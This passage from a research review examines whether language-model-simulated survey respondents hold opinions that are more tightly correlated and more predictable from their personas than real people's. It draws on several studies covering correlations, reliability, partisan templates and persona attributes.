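These corrections work only if errors on different questions are unrelated and each answer reflects a stable opinion. Someone who agrees with every statement regardless of its content makes related errors across questions, which can strengthen correlations instead of weakening them. And if Converse was right that many respondents have no stable opinions, the corrected correlation describes opinions that those people don't hold.

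Random error in simulated answers can hide excess consistency. Suppose half the personas have an 80% chance of answering yes on taxes and an 80% chance of answering yes on guns, while the other half have a 20% chance on each. The simulated public contains only two kinds of person, and their leanings on the two issues match perfectly. But drawing the answers at random adds noise. The reliability of the drawn answers is

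reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + average variance within a persona)

The variance between personas is 0.09 and the variance within each is 0.16, so reliability is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The answers on taxes and guns therefore correlate at only 0.36, even though the underlying leanings correlate at 1. If the human correlation were also 0.36, the simulation would pass the test. Asking the personas again would reveal the problem, because 32% would change their answer to each question.

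Any change that makes a model answer more randomly will seem to reduce excess consistency, so Bang and colleagues compare simulation methods at equal reliability, usually 90% of the human level.

### Individuals, groups and repeated runs

A correlation also depends on what each data point represents. A measure of constraint in a public should use one point per person. Williams and colleagues used group averages, so each of their points represents a whole group, such as liberals or Germans.

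Averaging removes the differences between people within a group, which may be most of the differences in opinion. In a hypothetical case, support for a tax rise in ten equally large groups is 32%, 36%, 40% and so on up to 68%. Support for gun control is the same as for the tax rise in every group, but within each group, people's views on the two proposals are unrelated. The correlation is 1 across the ten group averages but about 0.05 across individuals, so knowing a person's view on taxes barely helps in guessing their view on guns. If the people within each group who backed one proposal tended to oppose the other, the individual correlation could be negative while the group correlation stayed at 1. Inferring individual patterns from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

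A simulator could therefore reproduce group-level correlations perfectly and still make individuals far too consistent. It could also get the consistency of individuals roughly right but the group-level correlations wrong.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) treated each complete conversation with a model as one respondent. He correlated answers across repeated conversations and compared the results with correlations across human participants. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire, so an early answer could influence later ones. Strong correlations in this design show that a model's answers vary together from one run to the next. They are weaker evidence about simulated publics, where differences between respondents are supposed to come from their personas.

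## Are simulated publics more tightly constrained than real ones?

Early work suggested that language models reproduce the connections between real people's opinions fairly well. When Argyle and colleagues proposed simulated samples in 2023, one of their standards was pattern correspondence, which requires answers to be related to each other in the simulated sample as they are in the human one. They judged that GPT-3 met it. In one test, they had GPT-3 predict how each survey participant had voted and correlated the predictions with the real votes. A high correlation shows that the model can predict what sort of person votes Republican, but not that simulated Republicans disagree with each other about taxes or abortion as much as real Republicans do.

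Researchers have since measured more directly how closely opinions on different issues are related. In most of the simulated publics they examined, these opinions were more closely related than real people's, though in a few designs they were less closely related.

### Knowing which opinions go together

Models capture a good deal about which opinions go together. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements about public issues, which makes 2,016 pairs. Answers to some statements on quite different subjects were strongly correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

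Ma and Powell then gave GPT-4o one statement with an imagined person's answer and had it predict that person's answer to a second statement. They did this for every pair of statements and each of the five possible answers, using 20,160 prompts, and used the model's predictions to calculate a correlation for each pair. Across all pairs, the model's correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.80. Ma and Powell suspected that earlier successes, including Argyle and colleagues', might have depended on similar wording, since a model can often do well by repeating the answer to the most similarly worded question. But when they kept only pairs with dissimilar wording, the correlation was still 0.77.

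GPT-4o could get this result and still be much more consistent than people. A figure of 0.80 means that the pairs GPT-4o connects most strongly tend to be the pairs that people connect most strongly. The figure doesn't depend on the overall size of the correlations, so a model that doubled every human correlation would score a perfect 1.

GPT-4o's correlations were far off in size. They bunched up near −1 and 1, while human correlations formed a rough bell curve between −0.65 and 0.76. Much of this difference probably comes from the method rather than from excess consistency. Suppose two statements correlate at 0.4 among real people, and a forecaster who knows this has to name one answer on a scale from 1 to 5. If the first answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the best guesses for the second are 2.2, 2.6, 3, 3.4 and 3.8, which round to 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Those guesses correlate with the first answers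 at 0.89. Even a perfectly informed forecaster would seem to exaggerate, because the guesses leave out how widely real people scatter around them. So although Ma and Powell's experiment is good evidence about what GPT-4o knows, it is weak evidence about how constrained a public of simulated people would be.

An earlier version of *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* shows how hard real people are to predict. After seeing three or eight of a participant's answers, GPT-4o predicted another exactly 40% to 45% of the time, depending on which answers it saw. Even statistical models fitted to the human data were right only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 29% by chance.

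### Twenty-eight models on one survey

Barrie and Cerina's comparison of 28 models with the General Social Survey is the broadest so far. They used two of the measures described earlier, the first principal component's share of the variance and effective dependence. To account for sampling error and missing answers in the human data, they recalculated the human figures many times, each time drawing a new sample of respondents and filling the gaps with plausible answers. The simulated publics were still substantially more constrained.

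To locate the extra constraint, they also took the scales that best summarise the human answers and measured how much the simulated people differed along each one. The simulated people differed more than real people did along the leading scale, and much of the variation along the secondary scales was missing. In a hypothetical real public, the leading scale might run from left to right, while a second might separate people who trust institutions from people who don't, whatever their politics. Without the second scale, a simulated person's trust in institutions would be mostly predictable from how far left or right they are.

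The excess appears across many models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. Barrie and Cerina also found that holding the persona's attributes constant reduced constraint far more among simulated people than among real ones, so the attributes explain too much of the connection between simulated people's opinions. But the comparison covers one survey in one country, and both of its measures combine closely related questions with distant ones, so a gap on either measure could come partly from simulated people answering near-duplicate questions too similarly.

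### Three surveys and a human yardstick

Bang and colleagues avoided that problem by looking only at pairs of questions from different policy areas. They used three sets of American data:

- a study of newspaper opinion pieces, in which 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes
- the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they took 856 respondents and 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and civil liberties
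- an experiment on political messages, in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas

In the first and third studies, Bang and colleagues used only participants who had seen no persuasive material. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and did not adjust its answers. The table shows the average correlation between policy areas, with the human level set to 1.

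| Survey | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-piece study | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| General Social Survey | 2.36 | 3.23 | not tested |
| Spending experiment | 1.58 | 2.04 | not tested |

To measure how much two samples of real people differ by chance, Bang and colleagues randomly split each survey's respondents and compared the halves. The ratios between halves ranged from 0.98 to 1.08. The smallest excess in the table, 58%, is about seven times the largest difference between halves, 8%.

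Bang and colleagues reported ratios, but their random-answer baseline allows a rough estimate of the underlying correlations. Random answers produce only chance correlations, which average about 0.06 in size in samples of 155 people. The baseline reached 37% of the human level, so the human level must have been about 0.17. The reported ratios then put Qwen at about 0.30, Gemma at 0.48 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 0.80. If two yes-or-no questions each split evenly, someone who knew a person's answer to one could guess the other correctly about 59% of the time among real people, 65% with Qwen, 74% with Gemma and 90% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

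The models exaggerated the links between opinions more across policy areas than within them. Among real people, opinions on different policy areas are more loosely linked than opinions within one area, such as answers to two questions about climate policy. In the two surveys with several questions per area, the models exaggerated the links within an area by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately, so a simulated person's answers could be related only through the six attributes in the persona. Real people's opinions can also be related through many other things, such as religion, occupation, friends and temperament. The simulated answers were still more strongly correlated than real ones, which means that the models gave the six attributes far more weight than real people's answers justify.

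GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme result, 4.65, but it answered under different conditions. Its interface didn't provide answer probabilities, so Bang and colleagues had it answer all 14 questions in one go. Its answer on climate was already in the context when it reached taxes, so it could have made the two fit. Bang and colleagues didn't run it one question at a time, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the format.

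Format affects people as well. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives in general and with one part of their lives. The two answers correlated at about 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. The real respondents in the opinion-piece study also answered the whole questionnaire, so the human figure already includes any pressure towards consistency this created. In that respect, the all-at-once format is the fairer comparison. But that format can't fully explain the excess consistency, because Gemma reached two to three times the human level without it.

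### Could noisy human answers create the gap?

Random error in the human answers could explain the gap. By the earlier estimate, it could make a simulated public with the same underlying opinions look about 1.5 times as constrained as the real one. Qwen's ratio in the spending experiment was only slightly higher, at 1.58.

The objection assumes that simulated answers contain less error than human ones. Qwen's answers contain more, because the model often spreads its probabilities over several options, so the same persona gives different answers when asked again. If Qwen's simulated people had the same underlying opinions as real people, this extra error would make their answers appear less connected than human answers.

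Bang and colleagues measured both properties in the same simulated public, after adjusting the totals for each question to match human ones. They also tested a sharpened version of Qwen. Sharpening raises each option's probability to a high power, here the 20th, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. An option that started at 60% ends up with nearly all the probability, so the persona almost always gives the same answer. The table sets the human level to 1 throughout.

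| Survey | Qwen: repeatability | Qwen: correlation between areas | Sharpened Qwen: repeatability | Sharpened Qwen: correlation between areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-piece study | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| General Social Survey | 0.62 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Spending experiment | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2.10 |

Qwen's answers were about two-thirds as repeatable as people's but still correlated 1.4 to 1.5 times as strongly. When sharpening brought their repeatability up to the human level, the ratio rose to between 1.6 and 2.1. Noise therefore lowered Qwen's measured excess consistency and can't have created it.

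The objection is partly right for the other two models. Gemma's answers, with their totals adjusted in the same way, were 1.09 to 1.19 times as repeatable as human ones. Dividing its correlation ratios by those figures, as a rough correction, lowers their range from 1.7–2.4 to 1.6–2.2. GPT-6.1 Sol's unadjusted answers were 1.38 times as repeatable as people's, so the same correction would lower its ratio from 4.65 to about 3.4. Both models' ratios remain well above the human level.

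These corrections probably understate the excess, because real changes of mind also make people's answers less repeatable. The bias is likely largest for the General Social Survey, where Bang and colleagues had to use an earlier panel whose members were re-interviewed after two years.

Careless online participants can't explain the result either. The opinion-piece study recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where inattention is a common worry. The General Social Survey uses a national probability sample, yet the unadjusted excess was larger there than in the opinion-piece study for both models that Bang and colleagues tested on the survey.

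A narrower version of the objection remains. Asking a question twice reveals only the errors that change between interviews. Someone who misunderstands a question about bank regulation the same way both times will give the same answer, but that answer will be less related to their other views than their actual opinion is. Averaging several questions on each subject, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did with human surveys, would reduce this kind of error. But such errors would have to be very common to explain correlations that are off by a factor of two or three.

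The older dispute about non-attitudes affects which human correlation a simulation should match. On Achen's account it should match the correlation after removing noise, and on Converse's it should match the correlation as observed. Simulated publics built from these demographic and political personas show higher correlations than either, so they are too tightly constrained on both accounts.

### Do simulated people resemble real individuals?

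Kumagae and Kaneko measure the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, using whole sets of answers rather than two questions at a time, as correlations do. On their scale, a second human sample scores about 1, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37 on 100 questions from the American National Election Studies. The random procedure described earlier, which ignores all connections between opinions, scored 1.25, so the models did worse than it did, as they had on the World Values Survey.

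To find out why, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. They found two problems. One, which they call contraction, appeared in Gemma, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3. These models produced people who were unusually close to some real person (0.72 to 0.94, where 1 is normal) but left many other real people without a counterpart. In the earlier six-person example, a simulated public of only loyal partisans would have this problem in a country with many loyal partisans. Every simulated person would closely match a real one, but nobody would resemble Ruth, the Democrat who opposes abortion.

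On the election survey, the other three models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen and gpt-oss) produced simulated people who were further than normal from any real person (1.14 to 1.21), and further even than people with randomly assembled answers (1.08). They held combinations of views that hardly any real person holds. A simulated public can therefore be unrealistic because it includes such people, as well as because it includes too many typical ones.

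Excess constraint would produce contraction, but contraction doesn't prove excess constraint. Simulated people would also cluster too closely if they all chose moderate answers, and their opinions might then be barely correlated. Kumagae and Kaneko's work is best read as evidence that the combinations of opinions are wrong, and Bang and colleagues' correlations show in which direction.

Neither stronger models nor longer reasoning restored the missing people. Kumagae and Kaneko tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had smaller models reason for longer. These changes often improved coverage slightly, but they pushed the models towards contraction. Generating more people didn't solve the problem either. When they compared 100 real people with 10,000 simulated ones, the three open models they tested still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while the random procedure fell to 1.00.

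In the same study, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the totals for each question to match the human ones. All six models then covered real people better than the random procedure, which has the same totals, so the models' responses contain real information about which answers go together. The adjusted models still did worse than a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method that uses no language model and takes both the totals and the correlations from the human data.

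### The right strength with the wrong pattern

The World Values Survey covers religion, family, work and trust as well as politics, and results on it are more mixed. Libovický put 143 of its questions to four small open models without assigning them personas, and counted each run as a respondent. The models either gave a score straight away or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the overall strength of the correlations between answers, which is about 1.66 for real publics.

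| Model | Score only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Mistral | 1.77 | 2.80 |
| EuroLLM | 2.55 | 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.33 | 1.52 |

Four of the eight combinations are far above the human level of consistency, three are close to it and one is far below. Reasoning before answering made three models more consistent and one much less consistent. Because the models weren't given personas, these results are weak evidence about simulated publics. But they show that excess consistency isn't a fixed property of language models, since the same model can show twice the human level or slightly less than it, depending on how a researcher asks.

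Correlations between answers were almost exactly as strong in LLaMA 3 with reasoning as in people, but they linked the wrong questions. A measure of overall constraint would therefore have rated the model as realistic. Libovický measured how much two sets of correlations differ. The most dissimilar national publics, the American and the Iranian, differed by 0.95, while LLaMA 3 differed from the American public by 1.29. Every other model and format in the table also differed from the American public by more than 0.95.

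Williams and colleagues found an even weaker match to the human pattern across their ten group averages. A perfect match would score 1, and two halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.16 with persona prompts, and a version trained on text from each group scored 0.09. Combining the questions into 12 broad topics raised the persona-prompt score to 0.24 and lowered the trained version's score to about zero.

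This test can't detect excess consistency in individuals, as Kumagae and Kaneko proved. If the simulated Germans' answers were shuffled among them, separately for each question, each person's answers would no longer be related to one another. The German average on each question would stay the same, and the test uses only averages. The random procedure, whose simulated people have no connected beliefs beyond what their group shares, scored 0.994 on Kumagae and Kaneko's World Values Survey data, where two halves of the human data scored 0.995. Williams and colleagues' low scores therefore show that Phi-3 misrepresents how groups differ, which is a separate failing.

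Outside political and social attitudes, the evidence is scattered but points in a similar direction. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with twenty sources of human data and found that models often answer too consistently and alter the relationships between personality traits. It tests consistency mainly by repeating a question, so the consistency finding is mostly about repeatability. It also describes a study by Shen and Han of depression and anxiety questionnaires, in which simulated answers to related questions agreed closely but didn't group together as human answers do. Kutzner and colleagues cite work by Choi and others in which simulated people shared almost exactly the claims they believed, whereas belief and sharing were only moderately related in real people. Researchers have also found excess correlation among simulated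 philosophers.

### When simulated opinions are too loosely connected

LLaMA 3's score of 0.90 is one case of too little correlation. In Ma and Powell's results, GPT-4o also tended to underrate connections between statements that people link more strongly than the wording suggests, ranking 72% of those pairs lower than the human data did, but this doesn't identify a topic on which simulated opinions are too loosely connected. Ma and Powell picked these pairs because their human correlations were high for their wording, and any imperfect estimate will tend to fall short on pairs chosen that way.

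The clearest cases come from Anthology, a method Bang and colleagues included for comparison. The researcher has a model write life stories for randomly chosen American adults instead of describing a particular respondent to it. The model then answers a demographic questionnaire as each of these characters, and the researcher pairs every real respondent with a character whose answers fit. Finally, the model takes the survey as that character, given only the life story, which may never mention a party.

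With totals adjusted to match human ones, correlations between policy areas were 0.46 to 0.68 times the human level in five of the six combinations of model and survey. In the sixth, Gemma on the spending experiment, they were 0.16 times the human level, the same as for answers drawn at random. Noise explains part of this, because the characters' answers were only about half as repeatable as people's in the first five combinations and almost completely unrepeatable in the sixth. But the characters also differed too little by party. On the General Social Survey and the spending experiment, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 0.13 to 0.53 times the real gap.

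The same two models produced too much correlation when the persona stated a party and an ideology, and too little when the models had to infer them from a life story. The two kinds of persona also differ in length, style and how researchers match them to respondents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating party and ideology.

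## Do simulators impose a partisan template?

One explanation for excess consistency is that a political label in a persona, such as "Republican", triggers a partisan template, a standard set of positions on guns, taxes, abortion and other issues, whether or not real Republicans hold them all. American experiments support this explanation fairly well. But simulated Europeans are also far too predictable when their personas mention neither party nor ideology, so political labels can't be the only cause.

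### Exaggerated Democrats and Republicans

In 2023, political scientists saw signs of a partisan template in one of the first large tests of ChatGPT. They gave the model descriptions of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies, including each person's party, ideology and interest in politics, and had it rate social and political groups as that person on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones across the whole sample, but not within each party. Simulated Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind reached 10 or 20 points.

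The simulation understated the variety among partisans more than it exaggerated their averages. Real partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other one, and simulated partisans about 60. But the standard deviation of that gap, which measures how much individuals differ, was 31 points among real partisans and 16 among simulated ones. Many real Democrats are lukewarm about their own party or don't much mind the other, but the simulated electorate had few people like that. These ratings measure feelings about groups, though, not policy opinions, and ChatGPT filled in all of a person's ratings in one table, where each could influence the next.

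In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as if they were participants in a large American survey from 2021. They then used regressions to compare how strongly each characteristic predicted the real and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

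The errors fit that description. With GPT-3.5, simulated support for a policy missed the real level by an average of 10 percentage points across the whole sample, but by 18 points among Democrats, 17 among independents and 30 among Republicans. The overall error could be smaller than all three only if errors in different parties partly cancelled out, as they would if a simulator pushed Democrats too far one way and Republicans too far the other. All the models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

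Shor and colleagues also argue that accuracy falls sharply for rare combinations such as Black Republicans. Their GPT-3.5 figures don't support this, since the average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans. The party label seems to have caused the errors in both groups.

They then used all 30 answers to place every real and simulated person on a single left–right scale. Someone who takes the same side on nearly every question lands near one end. Polarization was higher among simulated people than among real ones for 26 of 27 models, and the median model showed about three times the real level. The paper is an unfinished draft, so the exact figures may change, but an excess that large is unlikely to disappear.

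### How much should a political label explain?

Real conservatives and liberals do disagree, so a gap between simulated ones is a fault only if it is larger than the real gap. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured this with what they call a stereotyping index. For a label such as political views, they calculated η² (the same measure as the *R*² for party described earlier) among both real and simulated people, then subtracted:

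stereotyping index = η² (simulated) − η² (real)

A positive index indicates over-determination, meaning a persona's attributes explain more of the variation in simulated answers than in real people's answers.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Claude and two of Llama on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The American personas included age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views, with political views on a seven-step scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the simulated answers.

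Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the simulated variation. Across the seven political groups, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24%. Confidence in banks is the stronger evidence for a template because there is hardly any real political pattern to exaggerate.

These two results are extremes. Across all the American questions and labels that Chen and colleagues examined, the median index was between +0.03 and +0.10, depending on the model and the prompt format. The index requires answers that can be treated as numbers, and only three of the ten American questions (happiness, gender roles and banks) had such answers. A second measure, which treats answers as unordered categories, covered all ten, including abortion and gun permits. Its median was also positive for both Claude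 models.

Small samples inflate both measures. Only about 100 simulated people answered each question. Even if their political views had nothing to do with their answers, chance differences between the seven groups would explain roughly (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 6%, of the variation. The human figures come from the full surveys and have almost no such inflation. Some of the smaller positive results may therefore be noise, but chance can't explain the gap between 1.5% and 67%. The inflation also doesn't explain why the larger model in each family had the higher index in every usable comparison, since both models had the same number of simulated people.

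Exaggerating the labels didn't help the models predict individuals. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that assigns each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. It was right 58.9% of the time on the American survey, and no model was more accurate.

### Simulated Europeans without a party

Suchecki and Florès left party and ideology out of the personas for their 14,000 simulated Europeans. Each persona listed 31 attributes: a country, nine facts about the person's circumstances (such as age, education, income and health) and 21 personal values (such as following rules, caring for nature and treating people equally). Each value came with the real participant's rating of how well it described them. The models answered every question separately.

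These simulated people were much easier to predict than real ones, which suggests that over-determination does not come only from political labels.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's own variance that the persona explains | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Variance the persona explains (total human variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance the persona leaves unexplained (same units) | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
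| Effective dimensions in 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In human units, the same attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation with Gemini as among real people, and 2.4 times as much with GPT-5-mini. On some questions, the persona alone produced more variation than real people show in total. For example, on whether children should learn obedience, the explained variance was 1.22 for both models and 0.23 for people. Interest in politics was an exception because the simulated answers varied too little for any attribute to explain much. 80% of Gemini's simulated people and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with a third of real people.

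Random error in the human answers can't explain this gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that for real people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini, more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to the median question would have to be noise.

Running each persona several times doesn't restore the missing variety either. When GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was 12% as large as the variation among real people that the persona doesn't explain.

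The effective dimensions in the last row are participation ratios. Under the formula given earlier, they correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for real people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Noise explains part of the difference here too. If human answers had a reliability of 0.7, the human correlation without noise would be about 0.28. The same correction for GPT-5-mini, whose measured reliability is 0.83, gives about 0.44. The 15 questions include three on trusting other people and two on climate change, so some of the excess may come from correlations between questions on the same topic rather than across topics.

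Florès founded FlashInsight, which offers synthetic samples. The paper's main conclusion, that simulated respondents can't stand in for individuals, doesn't obviously serve that business, although the paper also recommends them for exploratory research and for testing questionnaires. The researchers released their code and the models' answers, so others can check the analysis.

### The attribute closest to the question

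When the models were given no party, their answers depended mainly on values. Suchecki and Florès measured each attribute's contribution with a Shapley decomposition, adding the attributes to a regression in many random orders and averaging how much each one improved the prediction. The table shows each attribute's share of the predictable part of the answers.

| Source of the predictable variation | Real people | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
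|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Personal circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The value that mattered most was usually the one closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility to reduce climate change, how much a person cares about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's, but 25% in real people's answers, where country mattered more. On reducing income differences, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 67%, 48% and 14% respectively. Where no value on the list resembled the question, other attributes mattered most. GPT-5-mini's answers on life satisfaction depended mostly on income and health, and those on confidence in taking part in politics depended most on education.

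Simulated answers reflected no fewer attributes than real answers did. On average, the strongest attribute accounted for 36% of the predictable variation in people's answers, 34% in Gemini's and 36% in GPT-5-mini's. The models differed from people in which attributes mattered and in how much they mattered overall. The models also weighted the attributes poorly. Predictions from a regression trained on real answers, using the same 31 attributes, correlated at 0.44 with participants' actual answers, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the models.

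Answering from the closest attribute makes each opinion too predictable, but it doesn't necessarily make different opinions too closely connected. Suppose a simulated woman's answer on climate came only from her rating for nature, and her answer on redistribution only from her rating for equality. Across a population of such people, the two answers would be about as closely related as those two values are among real people. The same attributes have to influence many answers for the connection to be tighter.

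With GPT-5-mini, the rating for "understanding different people" was among the three strongest attributes for eight of the 15 questions, on subjects as varied as trust, immigration, climate change and redistribution. Equal treatment was among the top three for six questions, and helping others for five. A persona with high ratings on these values would therefore tend to be trusting, welcoming to immigrants, worried about the climate and in favor of redistribution together.

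### Hiding the strongest attributes

A regression can show that an attribute predicts the simulated answers without showing that the answers depend on it. To test dependence, Suchecki and Florès hid from GPT-5-mini the three attributes that best predicted the answers to each question, and had 1,000 personas answer again. In one version they deleted the lines listing those attributes from the persona. In the other they kept the lines but replaced each value with "not recorded", in case a shorter prompt made a difference by itself.

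Deleting the attribute lines reduced the variance that the persona explained from 0.43 to 0.23 in human units, and blanking out the values reduced it to 0.22. In both cases, a little over half of the answers changed, compared with about 30% between identical runs, so the answers did depend on those attributes.

The remaining 28 attributes explained 0.23 of the variance after the top three were hidden, up from 0.18 when the model received all 31. That increase made up for 19% of what the hidden attributes had contributed (14% in the "not recorded" version). In an earlier run that hid only the strongest attribute, the second strongest became the leading one for 13 of the 15 questions.

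Hiding information about a person made answers less varied on average, even though a vaguer description fits a wider range of views. The most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%, so the model defaulted to a standard reply when it had less information.

The averages conceal large differences between questions. For life satisfaction and loyalty towards leaders, hiding the top three attributes removed about 90% of the explained variance, and no other attribute took their place. For admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, hiding the top three increased the explained variance by about a quarter, and the persona's taste for new experiences became the leading attribute. GPT-5-mini can therefore substitute other attributes for the hidden ones, but they usually make up for only part of the lost explained variance.

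The layout of the persona may also have given values more influence. Suchecki and Florès always used the same order, with values last, directly before the question. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the order of the information in 200 GPT-3.5 personas 100 times, estimated support for a policy varied by between 6 and 20 percentage points across the runs, depending on the policy.

### Leaving politics out of the persona

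The 2023 thermometer experiment directly tested what political labels add. Personas with only political attributes produced almost the same errors as full personas. Personas with only demographic attributes produced much larger errors for politically charged targets, such as the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gay men and lesbians, but not for most racial and religious groups. ChatGPT couldn't recover the information in the political labels from age, race, income or education for the politically charged targets.

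Models still exaggerate the effects of other labels when personas leave out politics. Chen and colleagues' personas for the World Values Survey gave only country, age, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. One question asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure everyone is provided for. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while people simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 74. This is another extreme case, and education is hardly the attribute closest in meaning to the question, but a party label can't have caused the gap. Chen and colleagues also report exaggerated differences between countries, but those results are less secure because only about 90 simulated people, from as many as 63 countries, answered each question.

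Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, added political identity to some personas and removed it from others in a European test. Two small open models, a Qwen and a Llama, answered 42 questions as participants from 30 countries. For Qwen, Wang compared each country's average simulated answer with its real average. The two were uncorrelated (−0.03) when the persona gave only sex and age, and adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Also adding political identity (left–right position and party ties) lowered the correlation slightly. Removing political identity from a full persona made no detectable difference.

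This is weak evidence against a partisan template, because the personas didn't name a party and the test measured the accuracy of national averages, not how opinions fit together. In a more relevant result from Wang, about 95% of the variation that Qwen produced within a country was random variation between runs, even though the full personas included a left–right position. That leaves little room for stable differences between simulated left-wingers and right-wingers, so not every model applies a strong political template to every population.

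Wang's finding that country matters most seems to conflict with Suchecki and Florès's finding that models give country too little weight. The findings may differ because Wang's personas contained no list of values, which left the country name as one of the few clues to a person's attitudes, and because Wang compared countries rather than individuals.

When personas omit party and ideology, the results depend on what else the personas contain. Bang and colleagues used life stories that gave the models few direct clues, and the simulated opinions were too loosely connected. Suchecki and Florès replaced political labels with 21 explicit statements of what each person cares about, and the answers were again too predictable and too closely related.

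### A party package or a general habit?

These results leave two main explanations. Models may have learned packages of party positions, largely from American politics, which they apply when a persona includes a political affiliation. Or they may generally base their answers on whichever attribute in the persona seems most relevant, and give it far more weight than it has in real life.

The American results fit the general habit almost as well as they fit a partisan template. In Chen and colleagues' American personas, party and political views were the only attributes related to a person's beliefs. The rest were facts like age and region. The political labels would therefore be the closest attributes to nearly any opinion question, even one about banks. The general habit would look just like a partisan template whenever a persona consists of demographics and a party.

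The European results are harder to explain with party packages. The personas did not specify a political side, and the leading attribute changed with the meaning of each question. The general habit is therefore the better explanation of over-determination as a whole.

The habit can't be the full explanation, though, because it doesn't determine the direction of a label's effect. To make conservatives and liberals differ sharply over banks, a model needs some association between politics and banks, and real Americans' answers barely contain one. A learned package is a plausible source of that association. The package would then determine the direction of the label's effect, and the habit would determine how large the effect is.

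Leaving party out of a persona also doesn't remove politics from it. Many readers would associate equality, tolerance and concern for nature with the left, and obedience and tradition with the right. GPT-5-mini could have inferred a political side from the ratings and answered accordingly, which would explain why the same few values influenced so many answers. But the rating for nature dominated on climate, and the rating for rule-following dominated on obedience. That counts against inference being the whole explanation, because such question-specific effects would be less likely if the model were answering from an inferred side.

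An experiment could separate these explanations by making party and values conflict. Researchers might ask a model about climate change as a strong Republican who cares deeply about nature, and as a strong Democrat who doesn't care about it at all. The simulated Republican will be unworried if the model applies a party package, but worried if it answers from the attribute closest to the question. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Suchecki and Florès could run this test, because the American personas had no values and the European ones had no party. Surveys that record both attributes include real people with these profiles, so comparing their answers with the model's could also show how much weight each attribute should have.

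## Why do language models make people more consistent than they are?

A model can place both parties correctly on every issue and still simulate people whose opinions on different issues are far too strongly correlated. This happens if it leaves out whatever makes individuals differ from the average member of their party.

### The arithmetic of typical answers

Suppose each answer is the sum of two parts:

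answer = party part + personal part

The party part is +1 for every Democrat and −1 for every Republican, and the parties are equally large, so its variance is 1. The personal part covers everything else about someone, from their religion to a bad week in hospital. It averages zero, has variance *v*, and is unrelated from one issue to the next. Party then explains this share of the variation in each answer:

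*R*² = 1 / (1 + *v*)

The correlation between two issues is also 1/(1 + *v*), because party is the only thing the two answers have in common. If *v* is 9, party explains 10% of the variation in each answer and the issues correlate at 0.1. If *v* shrinks to ⅔, party explains 60% and the issues correlate at 0.6. The average Democrat is still at +1 and the average Republican at −1. But if the personal parts follow a bell curve, the share of Democrats who take their party's side on each of three issues rises from 25% to 70%.

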